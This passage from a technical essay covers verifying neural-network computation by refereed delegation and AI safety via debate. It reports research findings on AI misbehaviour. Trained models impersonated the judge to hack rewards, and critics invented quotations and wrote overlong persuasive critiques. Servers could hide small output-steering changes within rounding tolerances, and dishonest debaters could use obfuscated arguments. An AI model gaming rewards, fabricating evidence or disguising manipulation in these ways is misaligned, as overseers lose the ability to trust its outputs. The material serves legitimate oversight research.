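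Suppose two honest servers have to add 16,777,216, 1 and 1.

- Server A's chip adds from left to right. The first addition gives 16,777,217, which float32 can't store, so the chip rounds it to 16,777,216. The same thing happens with the second 1, and the total is 16,777,216.
- Server B's chip adds the two 1s first. It then adds 2 to 16,777,216 and gets 16,777,218.

Both chips followed the official rounding rules, but the hashes of their results are completely different, so each server appears to the other to be cheating. If they go to the referee, bisection will lead to this sum, and the server that added in a different order from the referee will lose. A referee that adds from left to right will penalize server B, even though its answer was exactly right.

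A large neural network computes enormous numbers of sums, many with thousands of terms, and different models of graphics card split each sum among their parallel units differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other differences between chips. Some multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Machine-learning software often has a "deterministic mode", but this only makes a computation repeatable on the same machine.

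### Verde, from a training run to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company that builds a marketplace for machine-learning computation. Their system ensures that honest servers produce exactly the same results. When servers disagree, it first finds the training step where they diverged, then the disputed operation within that step.

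Suppose two servers fine-tune a model for 8,000 steps and return different results.

1. During the run, each server saved a checkpoint every 400 steps. A checkpoint holds the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to continue training. Each server sends the referee the hashes of its 20 checkpoints. They agree up to step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
2. Both servers rerun those 400 steps, this time saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which they diverged and hash the state after each one. The referee learns that they first differ at step 2,617.
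3. Both rerun step 2,617 and list every operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash is the Merkle root of this list, so neither server can now invent a different one. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
4. Each server reveals its record of that operation, and the referee works out which record is wrong.

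The referee can often decide which server is wrong without carrying out the disputed operation. If the servers' records name different operations, the referee checks them against the client's description of the model. If the records give different inputs, it asks for a membership path to the agreed checkpoint or the training data, or checks the inputs against the output of an earlier operation that both servers accepted. This exposes a server that performed the right operation on the wrong data. The referee has to carry out the operation itself only if the records differ in nothing but their outputs.

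In this example, the servers rerun 421 steps, about 5% of the training. With 100 checkpoints at each level, they would rerun only about 1%, but the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

The referee does about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. In most language models, the largest operation is a matrix multiplication that compares the tokens in a text with one another. Verde can split this multiplication into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop could act as referee.

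### The price of identical results

Verde relies on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which adds the terms of every sum in a fixed order. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so a graphics card can still compute many entries at once. However, the fixed order within each entry leaves some of the card's parallel units idle.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, the standard machine-learning software, on several Nvidia cards. All the tests used float32.

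| Model | Graphics card | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

With 67% overhead per server, hiring two servers costs about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run. The multiple is probably higher in current practice, because developers usually train in 16-bit formats, which recent cards handle much faster than float32.

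Gensyn's later work gives a more realistic figure. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 H100 cards for about a month. On a single machine with eight cards, RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch, with both using a 16-bit format. Switching RepOps to 8-bit numbers reduced the gap to 6.8 times, and on all six machines it was 5.2 times. Two servers would then use about ten times as much computing time as one ordinary run. That is a lot for a large training run, but the overhead is still hundreds of times smaller than that of the fine-tuning proofs Xia and colleagues measured.

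Partly because of the overhead, Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks.

Open-1B has no referee. Gensyn published the training data and a hash for every step, and anyone can replay one of the 80,957 steps on a single consumer machine. Many volunteers are meant to cover the whole run together. Until they do, a dishonest developer could alter a step and hope that nobody replays it. If volunteers have replayed a random 1% of the steps, they have a 1% chance of catching the alteration if one step was altered, and about a 63% chance of catching at least one if a hundred were.

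Other methods get identical results with less overhead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inference on Nvidia cards can be repeated exactly at full speed if the server records its hardware, software and batch sizes, and avoids one class of instructions. The checker then needs the same model of card, so fewer people could act as the one honest server. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead uses only whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order, and gets identical results on different hardware.

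### opML and a contract as referee

Verde's referee can run on a laptop, but it would be hard to implement as a smart contract. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) note in *opML* that even multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 integer matrices would use over 3 billion gas. That would fill 50 Ethereum blocks at the current limit.

The opML system therefore continues the search below the level of a single operation. The two sides first use their ordinary processors or graphics cards to find the disputed operation. They then compile only that operation into instructions for a simple but slow emulated MIPS machine, much like Optimism's Cannon, and bisect again until they reach a single instruction, which the contract can execute.

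This also got around a memory limit. The MIPS machine could address only 4 gigabytes, but the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that Conway and colleagues used took up 26 gigabytes, so the machine fetched pieces of the model by hash when it needed them. When there was no dispute, the model ran on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card.

opML uses fixed-point numbers to make results identical. These are whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point, like prices stored in cents, and they can make a model slightly less accurate. opML also handles floating-point arithmetic in software, as Arbitrum does. Conway and colleagues estimate how much their two-phase search speeds up disputes, but they don't report timings for a dispute.

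They also adopt Mamageishvili and Felten's attention challenge to make sure somebody checks the answers. They estimate that this adds $0.002 to a request that costs $0.001 to compute. The overhead is 200%, but the total is still small, at $0.003 per request.

The delay is a bigger problem. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) puts the typical challenge window for opML at seven days, which is too long for someone who wants to act on a chatbot's answer immediately. It also warns that checkers need the full record of the computation, which can reveal users' prompts. The method suits public requests where money depends on the answer much better than private conversations. *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that the company ORA has used opML for millions of inferences without a successful attack, though that doesn't show how many people tried to attack it.

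### Accepting results that are close enough

Some newer systems allow honest servers to get slightly different results. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts a result if rounding could explain the difference between it and the challenger's. In a dispute, the proposer divides the model's operations into sections, and the challenger picks the first section whose output differs too much from its own. They repeat this within that section until one operation is left.

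On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, this slowed normal inference by 0.3%. Disputes over four models took 11 to 13 rounds and about 2 million gas, or $12 at 2 gwei per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether. The challenger had to do about as much computing as one run of the model requires.

The difficulty is deciding how large a discrepancy rounding can explain. When a chip adds n numbers in float32, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1)/2^24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers that are each 1 or −1, this limit is about 1. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 64, so a server could change it by more than 1% and stay within the limit.

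Rounding errors mostly cancel out, and in the language models that Yao and colleagues tested, the actual errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. TAO therefore has a second, much stricter limit, based on how much results differed between four types of graphics card on sample inputs. But this limit is not mathematically guaranteed, so a committee must rerun the disputed operation and vote. The protocol then needs an honest majority on the committee, not just one honest server.

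### What an attacker can hide

A server that swaps in a smaller model will usually exceed the limits by a wide margin. But a careful attacker can make many tiny changes inside the model, all within the limits, chosen so that together they change the next word.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen3-8B. With the worst-case limits, it produced the attacker's chosen word in up to 12.6% of attempts, depending on how unlikely the word was before the attack. A tighter theoretical limit, which assumes that rounding errors are random, reduced this to 2.4%. With the strict measured limits, no attack succeeded.

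The failure of these attacks offers only limited reassurance, because the attacker's replacement words were picked at random from the model's vocabulary and most were very unlikely to begin with. Even the failed attacks reduced the original word's scoring advantage by about 0.8, and by more than 2 when the limits were three times looser. A gap of 0.7 makes one word twice as likely as another, so an attacker could probably swap the model's top two words when their scores are close. A server might use this to recommend a sponsor's product when two brands score almost equally. Yao and colleagues suggest settling near-ties by a rule fixed in advance, which would leave the server less freedom to choose.

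Lower precision makes malicious changes easier to hide. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) finds that in bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, they can be as small as ordinary rounding errors, and it recommends float32 as the minimum for checking inference. It also says a server would rarely have time to work out such an attack before it had to answer. That helps in practice, but a server could prepare in advance for questions it expects. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) openly accepts the risk and treats any change within its error budget as noise.

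Tolerances seem more dangerous for training, where a server could push the model slightly in the same direction at each of thousands of steps. Yao and colleagues found that rounding errors didn't build up from one layer to the next during inference, but they didn't test an attack on a whole training run. Requiring exact equality would prevent such an attack, so it is probably worth the overhead for training. A tolerance is a reasonable choice for low-overhead inference in float32.

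### A correct execution and a correct answer

Even an exact match shows only that a server ran the specified computation on the specified data. The answer may still be false, and the model may still behave badly.

Gensyn's prediction market, Delphi, shows the difference between running a model correctly and getting a correct answer. People bet on future events, and a language model determines who won. Delphi went live on 22 April 2026 along with Gensyn's main network, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that the model's weights are fixed in advance and that anyone can rerun it on different hardware and get identical output. This prevents Gensyn from quietly changing a verdict. But if the model misreads a news report and outputs the wrong winner of a football match, every honest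 server will get the same wrong result, so there will be no dispute for a referee to settle.

Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system for testing AI models that uses Verde to check that a judging model's outputs were computed correctly. A client can therefore be sure which model gave a score, but the check doesn't show whether the score was deserved.

Replaying a training run can reveal that a developer used undisclosed data, but not that the disclosed data is biased or that somebody planted a backdoor in it before training began. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. The audit does guarantee that the model learned from the published data, so anyone looking for a backdoor is at least searching the right data.

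## AI debate as a dispute between two provers

A referee that replays a neural network can confirm which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is true. Debate is meant to check the answer itself. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

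Suppose a traveller asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express application takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare every possible destination.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, systems trained this way should learn that honest answers win. People could then use the trained system's answers without holding a debate each time.

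### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support this claim with a result from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can decide the problems in P. If one debater supplies evidence to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Letting a second debater object extends the class again, and so does each further statement. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

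The proof relies on the fact that any PSPACE problem can be written as a question about a game. The question is whether Alice has an opening move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on, until they reach a position the judge can confirm is a win for her. Alice can always win the debate if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

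| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 8 and 9 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 3. The judge's only other task was to check that her counts added up. For the numbers below 2^100, the same game takes 100 rounds. If Alice had started with the true total, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

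*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge can inspect only some points of the debate instead of reading all of it. The number of points grows logarithmically with the question's length.

### How debate maps onto refereed delegation

The prime-counting game is a form of bisection, and Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for a dispute about a long simulation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites Canetti and colleagues' work as a similar model of competing provers. The parts of debate and refereed delegation correspond roughly as follows.

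| Refereed delegation | Debate |
|---|---|
| Referee that can execute one step | Judge who can assess one small claim |
| Bisection | Choosing which part of an argument to dispute next, helped by cross-examination |
| One-step proof | The final claim, with the evidence for it |
| Bond | Training reward |
| One honest server | A debater rewarded for exposing the other |

A processor instruction has exactly one correct result, whereas a step in an argument about medicine or law may be vague, or true but misleading. A human judge may also make mistakes because of tiredness or prejudice, while Ethereum's contract executes the same instruction correctly every time. A dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the debate towards claims that people tend to misjudge.

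Debaters also have no equivalent of a state hash to hold them to their earlier reasoning, because a hash could prove that Alice hadn't changed her words but not what she meant by them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates between people in 2020 and found that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy for AI systems is cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. Since the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent later attacked, a dishonest debater must either settle all the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

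The biggest difference is that a rollup needs only one honest person to defend a correct state root, and anyone in the world can be that person. A debate has only two participants, often copies of the same model, and nobody can assume beforehand that either is honest, so honesty has to come from training. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and works on proofs from a single model instead.

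### Obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs it to win the prime-counting game, because he has to know which half Alice miscounted. With limited power, he can work this out for 16 numbers but not for 2^2048.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call it an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has smaller factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but her opponent Bob can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice divides that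 range in two and he has to guess again. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a tiny range that contains no factor, and Alice will win.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest one may look the same as a flawed one. Suppose one argument has 10,000 correct steps and another has 9,999 correct steps and one false one. A step picked at random from either argument will almost certainly be correct. Someone attacking the honest argument can also claim, as Bob does about the flawed one, that it contains a mistake but that they don't know where.

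The number-theory example is artificial, and Barnes and Christiano don't think it would cause trouble in practice. But they could apparently construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To do this, they pick a plausible claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, assume it is true, and repeat. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the errors are either.

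Bisection avoids this problem for deterministic programs because the honest server has run the program. It has the correct state at every midpoint, so it can always identify which half contains a disagreement. But this requires the server to do the entire computation, so it couldn't defend a result if the program were too long for it to run.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a human judges only that step. If the argument has T steps, each debater does work proportional to about T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant.

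The theorems treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but has no code to inspect. This makes it hard to replace the second debater with a validity proof. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main theorems about proofs from a single prover fail when a computation can consult an arbitrary black box. *How to Avoid Debate* extends such proofs to some computations of this kind.

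People also disagree with one another, so another version lets the oracle give random answers. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because she estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with it. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate increases that rate.

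The number of human judgments needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to the human answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result may change by at most K points. The judge needs a number of answers proportional to K², however long the argument is. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million answers about the disputed step, because the judge has to measure a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version would presumably provide less certainty.

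A more fundamental limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that a human could check in full. For a large program, she would need to explain every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument could be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to explore only part of the argument, which brings back the obfuscation problem. The theorems also do not cover the case where the human judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

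### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and later co-authors designed prover–estimator debate to deal with arguments that are too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process for that claim until they reach one a human can judge. She earns a reward for correctly saying whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low.

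Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice makes ten claims and he knows only that one is false, he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't locate the false one either, so she will probably pick a true claim, on which Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, and she gains very little.

This can also defeat honest arguments, so the guarantee covers only those that are ρ-stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion of a ρ-stable argument has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d levels of claims:

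- If Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and her arguments are ρ-stable, honesty earns her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times her chance of answering correctly, plus a small error.

Together these imply that Alice answers correctly with high probability in equilibrium. But with ρ = 4 and d = 5, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires that, for all but about one question in 400,000, she has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its parts. The proof's bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities.

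*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because 66 of the 99 papers about it are sound and support it, and the judge has agreed to accept the majority's view. If the majority doesn't support it, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be unsound or unsupportive, so Bob can pick one at random and have about a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she claims only 50 papers, a single bad one could be decisive, and his chance of picking it is one in 50. But Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

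With three levels of claims like this, Bob succeeds in at least 1 of every 64 debates on average, so 293 debates give him a 99% chance of exposing Alice. An exhaustive check would cover about 970,000 claims. Honesty is also the best strategy on every question and against any opponent, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy.

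Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The saving disappears when every step matters, as in a mathematical proof. If both halves of an argument have to be right, Bob has a one-in-two chance of picking the bad one. After 20 halvings, his chance of reaching the bad step is about one in a million, no better than if he had checked a step at random. In refereed delegation, 20 comparisons are enough because the honest server has already worked out every step.

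These protocols therefore limit obfuscation mainly by excluding delicate arguments. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced theirs in the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is. That seems right for long technical arguments, but the results are more useful for questions that people settle by weighing a lot of independent evidence.

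### Experiments with current models

In Irving and colleagues' original experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that couldn't see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Language experiments through 2024 had mixed results. Debate often helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win also helped in that setting. When the judge could see everything, the gains were smaller or absent.

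*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

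| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. This is a little disappointing, because in theory the power of debate comes from many rounds.

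None of these models had been trained for debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

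The baseline model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The stability is more valuable than the two extra points, because on questions without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

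The critic also cheated, winning almost every debate when it had no word limit by writing long critiques that persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect debate training to produce this kind of cheating by default. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it got more reward for attacking them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it learned very slowly. These results are some evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with a weak judge.

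Debate is intended for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) collected 507 judgments from people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

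Guessing would have given 50%, so the debates corrected many people but still left about two in five with the wrong answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

### When both debaters have the same blind spot

Rewarding Bob for exposing Alice's mistakes doesn't help if he would make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

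Later measurements also show that models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, 6 to 30 times as often as their pairwise correlations would suggest.

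*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that six frontier models chose the better of two answers with 89% accuracy on average, and that their errors had a correlation of 0.44. If one of these models is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is about 0.11 + 0.44 × 0.89, or 50%, compared with 11% if their errors were independent. By this estimate, a critic with the same pattern of errors would miss about half of Alice's mistakes.

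Two servers with the same bug agree, but a zero-sum debate always has a dispute because Bob earns nothing by agreeing. If he can't see the real flaw in Alice's answer, he has to attack something else, and the judge may correctly dismiss his objection and accept her false answer. Training then rewards Alice for the mistake. A judge that is also a language model may miss the same flaws as Bob. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models for this reason.

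Debate should work better against deliberate lies. If Alice knows her answer is false, a copy of her probably knows it too and has a reason to expose it. Barnes and Christiano were mainly concerned with this case, where a model understands the consequences of a harmful plan but doesn't reveal them.

Using a different kind of model as critic could help with honest mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the errors of frontier models had a correlation of 0.07 with those of open-weight models, compared with 0.42 with those of frontier models from other companies. However, the open-weight models were less accurate, and Elasky and colleagues found that a critic no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers may not help at all. Developers may therefore have to choose between a capable critic and an independent one.
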